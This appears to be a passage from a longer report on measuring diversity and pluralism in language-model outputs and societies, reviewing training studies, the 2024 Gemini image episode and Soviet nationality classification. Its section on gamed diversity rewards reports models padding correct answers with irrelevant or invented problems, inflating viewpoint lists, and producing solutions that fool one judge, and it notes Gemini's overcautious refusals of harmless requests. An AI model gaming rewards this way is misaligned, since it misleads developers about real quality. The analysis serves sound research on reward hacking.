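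Lee and colleagues report repeated runs only for the 3B model, so chance may explain some of the shortfall on the 7B model. It is safer to conclude that the diversity rewards failed to preserve approaches than that they destroyed them. One result favours DQO. After twice as much training, it kept 1.59 approaches on the 3B model, compared with 1.45 for ordinary training, though DQO's accuracy barely changed during the extra steps.

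Meanwhile, the measures that DIVER rewarded rose. Between steps 25 and 100 of training, 80.6% of the rise in the wording score came from greater differences between solutions with the same approach, and the equation score rose in much the same way. The 7B model trained on the equation reward also became more accurate, solving 39.4% of a set of olympiad problems at the first attempt, compared with 37.1% after ordinary training. A developer who looked only at accuracy and the diversity score would have had no reason to suspect that the model was using fewer methods.

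The lost methods were useful. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues had Llama 3.2 3B make 16 attempts at each problem and took the most common answer. That answer was right 45.0% of the time when all the attempts followed one approach and 57.4% when they were divided among four.

### When the judge's verdict becomes the reward

Since the surface measures failed, Lee and colleagues tried rewarding the 3B model directly for distinct approaches. GPT-5.2 was too expensive to run throughout training, so a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, grouped the correct solutions to each problem by approach. Solutions in larger groups then received smaller rewards. In one version, each solution in a group of n receives 1/n. The rewards in each group add up to 1, so the total for a problem is the number of groups, which is the Hill number of order 0. In another version, each solution receives 1/√n,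 and for a fixed number of correct solutions the total rises with the Hill number of order ½.

GPT-5.2 also counted approaches but took no part in this training, so its count could serve as a held-out measure. It counted 1.43 to 1.50 approaches in the models trained on the judge's reward, fewer than the 1.79 after ordinary training. The Qwen judge counted 1.66 to 1.79 in the same models, about the same as its 1.70 after ordinary training. GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than the Qwen judge before training, but within the first few steps it was counting fewer. With the square-root reward, the Qwen judge's count fell by 18% over training, while GPT-5.2's fell by 38%.

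Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write solutions that this particular judge would count as different approaches. The reward achieved little even by the Qwen judge's count, which ended below the untrained model's 2.03. They ran this experiment at only one model size, and a stronger judge might have done better. But this judge had a careful definition of an approach and explicit instructions to ignore notation and layout, and it still counted solutions as different when they used no new method.

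### From mathematics to values

The two causes of error probably apply to questions about values too. Chatbot answers to a moral question also share scaffolding, such as a restatement of the dilemma and a remark that people disagree, and a model can paraphrase a moral argument as easily as a proof.

*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) reports something similar for book reviews. The models wrote about a good range of aspects of each book, but their reviews often fell into only one or two clusters of perspectives. On average, human reviews covered 97.6% of a book's clusters, while five models covered between 28.5% and 43.4% with ordinary prompts. The paper calls the models' diversity "merely performative". Asking GPT-4.1 to write as different personas raised its coverage from 35.9% to 50.4%, so it could produce some of the missing perspectives when prompted differently.

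Surface variety can also hide part of the gap between models and people. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared comments on student essays from models and human teachers. The models' comments were 27 to 50% more alike than the teachers', measured by embedding similarity. Masking superficial variation in both sets widened the gap to 48 to 59%. Masking is a crude version of the test for cosmetic variation, because it removes a difference so that researchers can see what is left.

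*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) distinguishes two ways a story can express a culture, through names, places and objects or through differences in the narrative itself. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) found mostly the first in stories that gpt-4o-mini wrote for many countries. The plots were similar, and the usual setting was a generic small town with a few national stereotypes added. A measure that counted distinct names and foods would give such a collection a high score for cultural diversity.

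Other parts of the mathematical experiment don't apply to values. Two methods for solving an equation lead to the same answer, which a program can check, so it is fairly easy to separate method from wording. We have no such check for values. Two people may support the same law for incompatible reasons, and we can't use the definition of a mathematical approach to decide whether they hold one view or two. Notation also matters little to most people who use it, whereas a community may care about its language for its own sake.

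One way to automate the test is to look at consequences. Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, count outputs as different only if they give different useful results. Two molecules with the same core structure count once, as do two software repairs that change the same functions. They ranked 24 combinations of model and settings twice, once by surface diversity and once by the useful results they produced. Over five tasks, the top-five lists from the two rankings shared 11 of 25 places. Random lists would share about five, so surface diversity gives some indication of useful results, but the lists for software repair shared none.

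Even this benchmark's definition of "different" misses some variation, since Le Bronnec and Yokota acknowledge that two repairs to the same function may use different strategies. They could build the benchmark only because they chose tasks in which software can identify a useful result, and no existing software can identify a distinct way of life.

### Sameness of meaning and sameness of form

Researchers can measure meaning and form separately in everyday chatbot answers. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 25 metrics. Some compare content, while others compare vocabulary, grammar, layout or habits such as opening with "Sure!".

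They first checked what people mean by similarity. Eight annotators rated 90 pairs of answers for overall similarity, with three annotators per pair. A day later, they rated the same pairs separately for similarity in meaning and in form. The overall ratings depended mainly on meaning, but form had a separate effect. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings of meaning. A method that used the same embedding model, but matched each sentence with its closest counterpart in the other answer, had a correlation of 0.606. Embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.140 with the ratings of form, which was not statistically significant.

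This is partly good news for anyone who scores answers by embeddings, because adding headings and bullet points probably won't raise the score much. But rewording did increase embedding distances in the experiment on mathematical solutions.

The annotators also agreed more about form (0.606) than about meaning (0.329), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Meaning matters more for pluralism, but an organization that wants a score its auditors can reproduce will find form much easier to measure.

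Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models. For each metric they calculated how close the distance between models comes to the distance within one model:

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

D_within is the average distance between one model's repeated answers to the same prompt, D_between is the average distance between answers from different models, and D_random is the average distance between randomly chosen answers to any prompts. N is 1 when answers from different models are as similar as repeated answers from one model, and 0 when they are no more similar than random answers. The paper's summary is that the models "say similar things in different words". N was 0.905 for embedding similarity, 0.341 for shared wording, and 0.101 for whether an answer ends with a stock phrase such as an offer of further help.

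Trends over time also depend on the metric. Among five families of open models released between 2024 and 2026, the embedding distance between models fell by 10.0%, while the difference in their use of stock endings grew by 169.0%. A regulator who included stock endings in a diversity index would have recorded a large gain because some models had become much more likely than others to offer further help. Not all of the growing differences were this trivial, since the distance between models rose by 9.6% when measured by sentence matching, which tracks content better than whole-answer embeddings. Some of that rise may have occurred because the models' answers also came to differ more in length, and a long answer contains sentences that have no counterpart in a short one.

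### Choosing an embedding for the purpose

A company that scores diversity with embeddings has to choose an embedding model as well as a formula. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures with a benchmark called EmbDivBench. They built sequences of five datasets, each with 10,000 items, and changed only one feature within a sequence: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread across them, or how different the categories were from one another. A good measure should put the five datasets in the right order of diversity.

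On artificial data, six measures ranked the collections almost perfectly for all three features. On sentences from Wikipedia, which Su and colleagues sorted by topic, none did. Average pairwise distance did especially badly, and its correlation with the correct order fell to about half of what it had been on artificial data. Jiang and colleagues and Davey and colleagues used the same kind of measure, average similarity, to compare models. Su and colleagues advise against average pairwise distance and recommend graph entropy, which links the texts into a network and summarizes its structure, with the Vendi Score as the next choice. Their benchmark tests whether a measure can rank large collections by topic, so it doesn't overturn findings about the answers to a single prompt, but it is a reason to check those findings with other measures.

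Su and colleagues also replaced the embedding model with one that captures writing style. As they expected, the measures no longer tracked diversity of topic. They advise choosing an embedding that captures the intended dimension and checking that it does. A style embedding is suitable for testing whether a newspaper's columnists all write alike, but in a measure meant to track values, it would count cosmetic variation as pluralism.

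An embedding that captures topic isn't enough for values either. A sermon defending abortion and one opposing it share a topic, but a suitable embedding would have to place them far apart and place two paraphrases of the same sermon close together. Qiu and colleagues point out that modern embedding models mostly learn from search and matching tasks, which emphasize shared topics. To check whether a measure captures differences in values, someone could adapt the method of Su and colleagues by building collections of texts with two, three and four moral positions and seeing whether the measure ranks them correctly. They would first have to decide which positions are distinct.

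### Dialect, dress, ritual and creed

Two congregations might recite the same creed, one in an ancient language and the other in everyday speech. A measure of shared words would score the two texts as almost entirely different, while a good multilingual embedding would rate them nearly identical. If the first congregation switched to everyday speech, its members' beliefs about God might stay the same, so the difference would be cosmetic as a matter of doctrine. But some members may believe that the prayer works only in the old language, or that reciting the old words joins them to their ancestors, and they might leave if the language changed. Their belief about the language is then the difference that matters, and it isn't in the text of the creed.

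A small difference in wording can also have large consequences. Two creeds in the same language may differ by a single word, and that word may decide whether members of one church can marry members of the other. Almost any measure based on the text would rate the creeds as nearly identical.

Dialect is harder because, as Su and colleagues note, the boundaries between dialects are often unclear. Suppose two neighbouring valleys pronounce their vowels differently and have different words for farm tools. If everyone woke up tomorrow with the same speech, they might otherwise live as before, which would make the difference cosmetic. But if employers in the capital refuse to hire anyone with one of the accents, who gets work would change if that accent disappeared, so the test correctly classes the difference as more than cosmetic. That doesn't mean a government should preserve the accent, since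 it may matter only because employers discriminate against it.

Over time, a cosmetic difference in dress can become part of how people live. If an official gave each of the five communities its own colour of hat, visible variety would rise and nothing else would change at first. Three generations later, people might use the hats to recognize one another and refuse to take them off.

Two ceremonies can look identical but have different roles in people's lives. In one village, families forgive one another's debts at the end of the harvest ceremony. In another, the tourist board pays performers to make the same gestures on the same day. If the ceremonies ended, the first village would lose its way of settling debts, while the second would lose a tourist attraction. A state can even prefer the tourist version, as the Soviet formula "national in form, socialist in content" suggests.

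### Who can call a difference cosmetic?

These cases support an objection to the idea of cosmetic variation. An outsider who calls a ceremony or a dialect cosmetic may not know what it does for people. The majority may also benefit from this judgment, because it is easier to close a minority's schools after deciding that its language is only another way of saying the same things. The test can be unfair to some ways of life because it assumes that people can separate what they believe from how they express it. Someone whose religion consists mainly of performing certain acts correctly may be unable to separate the two.

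One option is to ask the people who live with a cultural difference whether it matters. *TALES* (2025) did something close to this. It recruited 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages in India to judge stories that six language models had written about their cultures, in English and 13 Indian languages. The prompts covered four layers of culture (symbols, heroes, rituals and values), from a visit to a local market to a young person torn between a traditional value and a personal desire. The annotators looked for misrepresentation, but the same people could also be asked which differences matter. With fewer than two annotators per place on average, though, a whole town's answer would often come from one or two people.

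Members of a community also disagree, and many people are bad at predicting what they would do if a familiar practice disappeared. If money or council seats depend on which differences matter, community leaders have a reason to call every difference sacred. It would help to ask ordinary members before anything depends on their answers, and to look at what they already give up for the difference, such as a day's wages for a holy day or a job that forbids headscarves. Such sacrifices are evidence that a difference matters, but a lack of them proves little, since people may not have to give up anything to keep a practice that nobody opposes.

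Some differences will remain doubtful, and whether to count them depends on how people use the measure. Lee and colleagues told their judge to merge solutions when in doubt, which is sensible when the aim is to stop a model from getting credit for paraphrases. If a statistics office followed the same rule, it would stop counting communities whose differences outsiders found unconvincing, and its index could no longer show that those communities were disappearing. A measure used as an indicator should therefore usually include doubtful differences, while one used as a reward should usually leave them out, because an optimizer can produce them in any quantity.

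## How generative models have gamed diversity and pluralism rewards

Several research groups have trained language models to raise a diversity score, and some have reported what went wrong. During training, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, software scores them, and an update to the model makes high-scoring answers more likely. These experiments used small models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, so a more capable model might find exploits that nobody has recorded yet.

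### Rewarding the volume between answers

DQO, one of the methods that failed to preserve distinct approaches in the tests by Lee and colleagues, comes from Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*. It rewards a group of answers for their quality and for how much space their embeddings span. One can picture each embedding as an arrow of length 1. Two arrows that point in nearly the same direction enclose a thin sliver, and two arrows at right angles enclose a square. DQO measures this with a determinant, a number calculated from the table of similarities between the answers. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is

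1 × 1 − s × s = 1 − s²

For two answers, the determinant of their similarity matrix is the square of the area enclosed by the vectors that represent them. It is 0 if the answers are identical, 0.19 if their similarity is 0.9, and 1 if they have nothing in common. For three answers it is the square of a volume, and the same calculation works for larger groups. The training reward adds a weighted logarithm of the determinant to the answers' quality scores.

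A simpler reward would use the average distance between answers, with distance defined as one minus similarity, but it can score a set containing duplicates as highly as a set without them. Suppose four answers form two pairs of duplicates, and the pairs have nothing in common. Their average distance is 0.67, the same as for four different answers in which every two have a similarity of one third. The determinant is 0 for the first set and 0.59 for the second, so rewarding the determinant discourages repetition.

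Chen and colleagues tested this by asking each model 100 times to recommend a city to visit and give a reason. A model trained only for quality recommended Tokyo 97 times and New York three times. A model rewarded for average distance recommended New Orleans 48 times, Asheville 37 times, Budapest eight times and Barcelona seven times. Two cities still made up 85 of its 100 answers, much as the optimizer left community B empty in the earlier example. New Orleans and Asheville are both in the American South, so part of the distance between those answers probably came from the reasons rather than the cities.

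The model rewarded by determinant named 11 cities. Budapest came up 45 times, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi seven, and the others once each. The order-2 Hill number is 1.06 for the quality-only model, 2.64 for the average-distance model and 3.42 for the determinant model. The determinant model did best, but by less than the count of 11 cities against four suggests.

### Irrelevant text after the right answer

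A worse failure occurred on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. A program checked only whether the final answer was correct, while the diversity bonus applied to the whole response. The model learned to solve the problem and then add random or irrelevant text, which made its responses more different from one another without lowering the reward for correctness. In one example, the prompt asks how many coins Gretchen has. The model correctly answers 110, then starts on a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five.

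Chen and colleagues tried to fix this by multiplying the diversity bonus by the similarity between the response and the prompt. Text about powers of five would then reduce the bonus, because it has little to do with Gretchen's coins. The model gamed the new reward too. Asked how many hours Bobby spends on lunches and breaks, it correctly answered five and then made up a new problem about how long Bobby walks his dog. The addition was still useless, but it mentioned Bobby and involved minutes, which was enough to make it resemble the prompt.

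Chen and colleagues report that the padding disappeared when they replaced the answer-checking program with a reward model, which is a separate model trained to judge the quality of a whole response. Padding lowers that quality score. They support this claim with examples and an explanation, but not with counts from before and after the change. They also acknowledge that developers often prefer a simple correctness check for reasoning tasks, and that DQO isn't safe to combine with one.

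With the reward model in place, DQO brought some benefit. The model solved 76.3% of the arithmetic problems on the first attempt, about the same as the 76.8% after ordinary training. But with ten attempts, it got at least one correct answer for 91.2% of the problems, compared with 87.9%. Padding could not easily produce this gain, because an attempt counts only if its answer is correct.

The evidence that the answers became more diverse in content is weaker. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the diversity of each model's responses, and the scores favored DQO on all four kinds of task. But GPT-4o-mini's written reasons often cited surface features. For general instructions, it credited DQO with markdown-like formatting. For short stories, it gave DQO a score of 0.8 and cited the variety of names and professions, although it also noted that the stories were usually about retired people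 reflecting on their past. In a small human study, people rated DQO's answers as more diverse for 17 of 18 prompts and equally diverse for the other, but they may have been reacting to the same features.

A constant in DQO's formula also affects how much quality the model gives up. The logarithm of a determinant near zero is a huge negative number, which makes training unstable, so DQO adds 1 to each diagonal entry of the similarity table. For two answers, the determinant then ranges from 3 for duplicates to 4 for unrelated answers. Adding 0.1 instead changes the range to 0.21 to 1.21 and makes the reward for turning duplicates into unrelated answers about six times larger. When Chen and colleagues made this change, the share of distinct four-word sequences in answers to general instructions rose from 0.69 to 0.96, and the average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44. Using 0.5 raised diversity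 somewhat without lowering quality.

### Rewarding coverage of viewpoints

A reward for covering viewpoints should be closer to pluralism than a reward for distance, because it specifies which differences count. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained models directly on Overton coverage using OP-GRPO. Each situation in their data, such as playing video games when there is no work to do, has a reference list of at least five viewpoints. The model writes its own list in a fixed format, then a summary for the user, and software compares the two lists.

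Most of the reward is for coverage, the share of reference viewpoints that match an entry in the model's list. An entry can match only one reference viewpoint, and the embedding similarity between them must be at least 0.70. Coverage of 80% or more earns the full 1.5 points, and lower coverage earns fewer. Uniqueness, the share of the model's entries that remain after merging near-duplicates, earns up to 0.3 points, and correct formatting earns up to 0.2.

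The scoring rewards long lists because viewpoints that match nothing in the reference set carry no penalty, as long as they are distinct. Suppose a situation has ten reference viewpoints and the model lists ten distinct viewpoints, five of which match. It earns 0.9 points for coverage and 0.3 for uniqueness. If it adds ten more distinct viewpoints and only three of those match, coverage reaches 80% and the total rises from 1.2 to 1.8.

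When Fu and colleagues removed the uniqueness reward, the 3-billion-parameter model's responses kept getting longer after about 20 training steps. They describe this as reward hacking, in which the model writes more to raise coverage without adding distinct perspectives. With the uniqueness reward, the length levelled off even though that reward doesn't penalize irrelevant viewpoints, perhaps because a small model soon runs out of entries that the software accepts as distinct.

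Fu and colleagues tested the trained models on new situations, using a separate language model to estimate the probability that an answer expresses each reference viewpoint. On situations with five reference viewpoints, the model trained without the uniqueness reward wrote longer answers but scored slightly lower (53.9 versus 54.6 with the reward).

Too much weight on uniqueness did more damage. The score of 54.6 comes from a reward that weights coverage five times as heavily as uniqueness. At a ratio of three to one, the score fell to 48.8, and at one to one, to 43.7, while measured uniqueness rose only from 97.7% to 99.0%. A list with a single entry has perfect uniqueness, so a heavy weight may lead the model to leave out any viewpoint that resembles one already on its list. But real viewpoints often resemble one another, because people can agree about most of an issue and disagree about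 the part that matters to them.

Training on a careless version of the coverage reward was worse than no training. This version used a general-purpose embedding model and let several entries match the same reference viewpoint. On the situations with five viewpoints, the model trained on it scored 30.1, while the original model scored 33.2 when simply prompted for multiple perspectives.

### Does better coverage carry over?

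Fu and colleagues also tested their models on OvertonBench, a benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that scores an answer by the share of opinion groups it represents. The table compares models that were only asked for several perspectives with the same models after training. Scores on Fu and colleagues' own test are averages over situations with different numbers of reference viewpoints.

| Model | Own test, prompted | Own test, trained | OvertonBench, prompted | OvertonBench, trained |
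|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.9 | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | – | 0.441 | – |

All four trained models beat GPT-5.4, a far larger model, on the researchers' own test, but none beat it on OvertonBench. The Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved by 72% on the first test and by 10% on the second. One would expect this pattern if the training had mostly taught the models to match a particular set of reference lists.

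There are more innocent explanations. The two scores use different scales, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, though that can't explain why GPT-5.4 is behind the trained models on one score and ahead of them on the other. The situations in the training data also differ from the social and political questions in OvertonBench, and models do better on the kinds of questions they were trained on. A small model may also know less about American politics than GPT-5.4. Chance could also have played a part, because OvertonBench has only 60 questions, and a gain of 0.033 equals two questions going from no coverage to full coverage. But all four models improved, which is some evidence that the training taught them something general.

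The prompts may explain much of the gap on the researchers' own test. The prompt for GPT-5.4 and the untrained models asked for historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented viewpoints, but the reference lists mostly contain values, rights and duties, such as a right to leisure or a duty to contribute to society. An untrained model could give a thoughtful answer organized by economics and history and still miss many of the listed viewpoints. The trained models had learned the format of the reference lists, which accounts for part of their gain, though it isn't cheating.

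If anything, the OvertonBench comparison favored the trained models. Fu and colleagues changed the instructions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which predicted how well each answer would represent the people in the benchmark. Under the original instructions, Gemini judged whether the whole answer represented a person's view, which Fu and colleagues thought was unfair to answers with many perspectives. They had it judge instead whether the answer contained at least one clear perspective that matched the person's view. They acknowledge that this measures something different. They scored every model this way, so the change doesn't explain GPT-5.4's lead. But a list of viewpoints should do well under the new instructions, and the gains were still modest for three of the four models.

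A language model wrote the original reference lists and people reviewed them, although Fu and colleagues call them "human reference perspectives". After the researchers removed duplicates, another model, Qwen3-14B, wrote extra viewpoints for about 3,300 of the 30,781 situations, and people checked and lightly edited these. Reviewers can reject a bad entry much more easily than they can notice a missing one. If language models rarely mention a viewpoint, the reference list will often lack it too, and a model can get full marks without including it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may favour the values of majority groups.

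Some entries also differ mainly in name. In a published answer about stealing from a corrupt government to repay the people it robbed, the trained model lists 13 perspectives. Two of them, "rule of law" and "duty to uphold the law", object that theft is illegal, and a third is a duty not to steal. The answer covers several real disagreements, but probably fewer than 13.

To check that the scores weren't an artefact of one scoring model, Fu and colleagues repeated the test with two other models and a stricter threshold, and training still brought large gains. The result therefore doesn't depend on the scorer, but every scorer used the same reference lists. GPT-5.4 also rated the answers for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and training raised the 3B model's average rating from 4.14 to 4.54 out of 5. The answers were therefore readable, unlike the gibberish that some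 diversity rewards produce. Most plausibly, the training improved coverage somewhat, but by less than the researchers measured.

### Gemini's pictures of people

The best-known case of a model producing the wrong kind of diversity occurred in February 2024, when users asked Google's Gemini chatbot for pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War or America's founding fathers. Some of the pictures it generated showed people of several ethnicities. After these pictures spread online, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Nobody has shown that the case involved training on a diversity index.

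Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the failure in a statement on 23 February. He said the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because a user who asks for football players or someone walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He also said the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. In late August 2024, Google began letting some paying users generate pictures of people again, with a newer image model.

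The rule was sensible for pictures of football players but failed when Gemini applied it to requests that already determined who should be in the picture. A diversity index could not have detected this mistake, since pictures of soldiers of several ethnicities would have scored higher than accurate ones. The pictures also did not make anyone's values or way of life more visible, and gave a false impression of who had fought for Nazi Germany.

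### Making diversity optional and conditional on quality

Language models face the same problem with questions with one right answer, because a model trained to vary its answers might also give different dates for Einstein's birth. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes MoDA, a method that lets the user or developer decide when to ask for variety. During training, the model answers each prompt six times under instructions such as "You are role 1", and it learns to answer differently in each role. When it isn't given a role, it answers normally.

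MoDA's diversity reward depends on the embedding distance between an answer and its nearest neighbour among the other five. Duplicates earn nothing, however far they are from the rest, which avoids the problem with the two cities. An answer must also pass a quality threshold to earn any diversity reward. The threshold is based on a reward model's scores for five answers sampled from the original model for each prompt. The reward also includes separate penalties for excessive length, switching language and faulty formatting.

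The researchers tested how much the gate matters by training other versions of the model on Qwen3-8B. The table shows the average accuracy on seven standard tests when the model answers in its roles, followed by two measures of diversity on open-ended prompts. One is embedding distance, which is close to what the reward measures. The other uses a discriminator, a separate classifier that estimates whether two answers are conceptually distinct.

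| Reward | Accuracy in roles | Embedding distance | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 61.8% | 0.131 | 0.401 |
| Diversity only | 10.7% | 0.993 | 0.656 |
| Sum, diversity weight 1 | 68.0% | 0.204 | 0.422 |
| Sum, diversity weight 10 | 5.7% | 0.976 | 0.632 |
| Sum, diversity weight 100 | 5.4% | 0.970 | 0.621 |
| MoDA, with quality gate | 71.6% | 0.257 | 0.444 |

A model rewarded only for diversity reached nearly the maximum distance and got almost everything wrong. Adding the quality and diversity rewards together worked when diversity had a low weight, but the model collapsed at higher weights. MoDA kept its accuracy even though it also gives diversity a weight of 100. The accuracy tests detected the collapse, but a held-out measure of diversity would not have, because the discriminator gave its highest score to the model trained only for diversity.

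After longer training, MoDA raised the embedding distance on open-ended prompts by 265%, from 0.132 to 0.482, while the discriminator's score rose by 18%, from 0.400 to 0.472. The trained measure, embedding distance, again rose more than the independent one, but these percentages exaggerate the difference because the discriminator's score started much higher. If the scores of the model trained only for diversity mark the top of each scale, MoDA moved 41% of the way up on embedding distance and 28% on the discriminator.

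The average accuracy of the model without roles also rose, from 62.9% to 73.2%, though most of the gain came from two of the seven tests. Diversity and quality both improved on NoveltyBench, a set of creative prompts where a reward model scores the answers. When the model proposed scientific hypotheses, diversity rose sharply but quality fell slightly, from 4.03 to 3.80 out of 5.

The same method pushed diversity too far when the researchers let the model reason step by step before answering. On NoveltyBench, the embedding distance rose from 0.258 to 0.800, and the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. On the open-ended prompts, the distance reached 0.909. This is suspicious because two sensible answers to one question should normally share at least a topic. The quality figure paired with this result is accuracy on the seven standard tests without roles, so it doesn't show whether the diverse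 answers were any good.

The gate's reward model tends to give long answers higher scores, and GLM-4-9B, another base model, learned to add unnecessary introductions that raised its quality score during training. GLM-4-9B's NoveltyBench score fell from 4.14 to about 2.7. Removing the introductions raised it only to 3.3, so they explain less than half of the loss. The model also mixed languages so badly that the researchers had to increase the penalty for this at least a hundredfold.

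DARLING, an earlier method that rewards quality and diversity together, multiplies the two scores, so an answer with almost no quality earns almost nothing however unusual it is. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports retraining DARLING for comparison with its own method. With DARLING's original training recipe, the embedding distance on open-ended prompts rose from 0.132 to 0.185, and accuracy barely changed, from 62.9% to 62.7%. With MoDA's training data, the distance was 0.203, but accuracy fell to 57.9%. These results suggest that DARLING can modestly increase diversity with little loss of accuracy, though the developers of a competing method ran the comparison and may not have achieved DARLING's best performance.

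MoDA's most convincing result is also its simplest, because shades of blue can be counted without an embedding. When asked for a shade of blue 100 times, the original Qwen model named 18 different shades and MoDA named 40. The published examples for a less constrained request, a cocktail made with rum, are harder to judge. The original model suggested a piña colada three times and a margarita, which normally contains tequila, three times. MoDA suggested a mojito and five drinks with names such as Jungle Drifter, Midnight Mallard and Phantom of the Caribbean. Those three drinks all contain dark rum, pineapple juice, lime juice and something sweet.

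## Groups created or split to raise the count

A government can raise its count of communities without any change in its population. A manufactured group is one that somebody creates, splits, relabels or stages because something depends on how many groups there are or who belongs to them. Every diversity index is vulnerable to manufactured groups because it starts from a list of types that somebody has to draw up.

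There are four ways to raise the count of groups. In relabelling, people move to a different entry on a form but otherwise live as before. In splitting, an official or a group's leaders turn one entry into several. Staging means setting up a party, church or association that looks independent but takes orders from somebody else. In simulating, software produces what a group would have said or written, so the group needs no members.

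In the best-documented cases, people were responding to a land law, an ideology or an election, not to a diversity index. The cases still show how easily the list of groups changes once something depends on it.

### Splitting one community into three

The society of 1,000 people in the earlier example, with communities of 600, 200, 100, 50 and 50, has an order-2 index of 2.41. Its squared shares add up to 0.415, of which the largest community contributes 0.36. If the statistics office decides that this community is really three communities of 200 (northern, southern and coastal, say), each contributes 0.04. The total then drops to 0.175 and the index rises to 5.71, although nobody's beliefs, school or neighbours have changed.

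An index that accounts for similarity between communities can prevent this, but only if the similarities are right. If s is the similarity between any two of the three new communities, the sum becomes 0.175 + 0.24s. The table shows the index for several values of s, and for the extreme case in which each of the 600 people becomes a separate community.

| Similarity between the new groups | Three groups of 200 | 600 groups of one |
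|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.71 | 18.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.39 | 4.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.56 | 2.64 |
| 1 | 2.41 | 2.41 |

With a similarity of 1, splitting doesn't raise the index. If the fragments of each community have a similarity s above 0 to one another, the index can't exceed 2.41/s, however finely the office splits all five communities. At 0.9 the ceiling is 2.68, so a slightly wrong table does little harm. At 0.5 it is 4.82, twice the original value. An official who controls the table can therefore inflate the index without claiming that northerners and southerners have nothing in common. Claiming that they are about half alike is enough, and few people would know how to refute that.

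Changing the order of the index gives only limited protection against splitting groups. Splitting the majority into three raises the order-0 index from 5 to 7, the order-1 index from 3.18 to 6.16, and the infinite-order index from 1.67 to 5. The higher orders gain the most in proportion because they give little weight to tiny groups and depend largely on the size of the largest group. They do resist the splitting of small groups. If one of the communities of 50 splits into ten groups of five, the plain count rises from 5 to 14, while the order-2 index rises only from 2.41 to 2.42. A statistics office that chooses a high order to discourage splitting small groups therefore increases the proportional gain from splitting the majority.

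### How many nationalities did the Soviet Union have?

The Soviet government faced this problem with real people. The Bolsheviks had promised self-determination to the nationalities of the old empire, and after taking power they had to determine what those nationalities were. Hirsch recounts in *The Soviet Union as a Work-in-Progress* (1997) that ethnographers met in Petrograd in January 1924 to discuss a directive to define nationality and find rational criteria for classifying the population. Nationality was a new census category, since the tsarist state had sorted its subjects by religion and native language.

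The 1926 census produced several totals for the number of peoples. Its explanatory notes gave 184, including 12 small peoples that officials had struck off the list in 1927. A published list that also included four Georgian subgroups had 188. The ethnographers' own commission printed a list of 169, and the tables of results covered 166, plus some subgroups and peoples whose status was still undecided. The largest total is more than 10% higher than the smallest, though all of them describe roughly the same population at roughly the same time.

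*The USSR as a Communal Apartment* (Slezkine, 1994) shows that the experts also changed their criteria for similarity from one case to the next. One ethnographer used only mother tongue and concluded that Lithuanians who spoke Belorussian were Belorussians. For the Adzhar, who were Muslims and spoke Georgian, religion outweighed language, and they got their own republic. A similar appeal failed for the Khemshil, who were Muslims and spoke Armenian. Differences of language, culture and religion among the Kazakh, Kirgiz and Turkmen could be negligible, so most ethnographers went by clan genealogies, which the nomads took very seriously. In a similarity table based on language, Georgians and Adzhar have a similarity of 1, while in one based on religion their similarity is much lower. Both tables are defensible, but the Adzhar count as a separate group only in the second.

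For about a decade, Soviet policy favoured splitting groups. Officials said that the Chechen and the Ingush were different nationalities, that Mingrelians were different from Georgians, and that the Greeks of the Black Sea coast were different from the Greeks of Greece. Each was supposed to need its own literary language, press and schools. Between 1928 and 1938, the number of newspapers in languages other than Russian rose from 205 to 2,188, and the number of languages with their own newspaper rose from 47 to 66. Slezkine remarks that readership wasn't immediately important, because officials expected supply to create demand. An index that counted newspaper titles would have shown a tenfold gain, although by 1938 the state was executing people for forms of nationalism it condemned.

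Some of the variety was real. By 1927, 93.7% of Ukrainian children in elementary school were taught in Ukrainian, and the language of instruction matters a great deal to a child. But the government encouraged only cultures that were "national in form and socialist in content", partly to weaken regional, religious and clan loyalties, as Wojnowski notes in *The Soviet People* (2015). The number of nationalities could therefore grow while other kinds of difference, which nobody was counting, disappeared. By the end of the 1930s every union republic had its own writers' union, theatre, opera company and national academy, all built to the same plan, and the new Bashkir Opera's first productions, in 1936, were the Russian opera *Prince Igor* and Mozart's *The Marriage of Figaro*.

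The number of official nationalities later fell from 172 to 106 and eventually to 60, according to *Empire of Nations*, the Wilson Center's summary of a 2007 talk by the historian Francine Hirsch on her book. Stalin had mentioned 60 in a speech, and ethnographers took it as a signal to cut the list further. They had reason to pay attention, since the government suppressed the results of the 1937 census, arrested the specialists who ran it and shot many of them.

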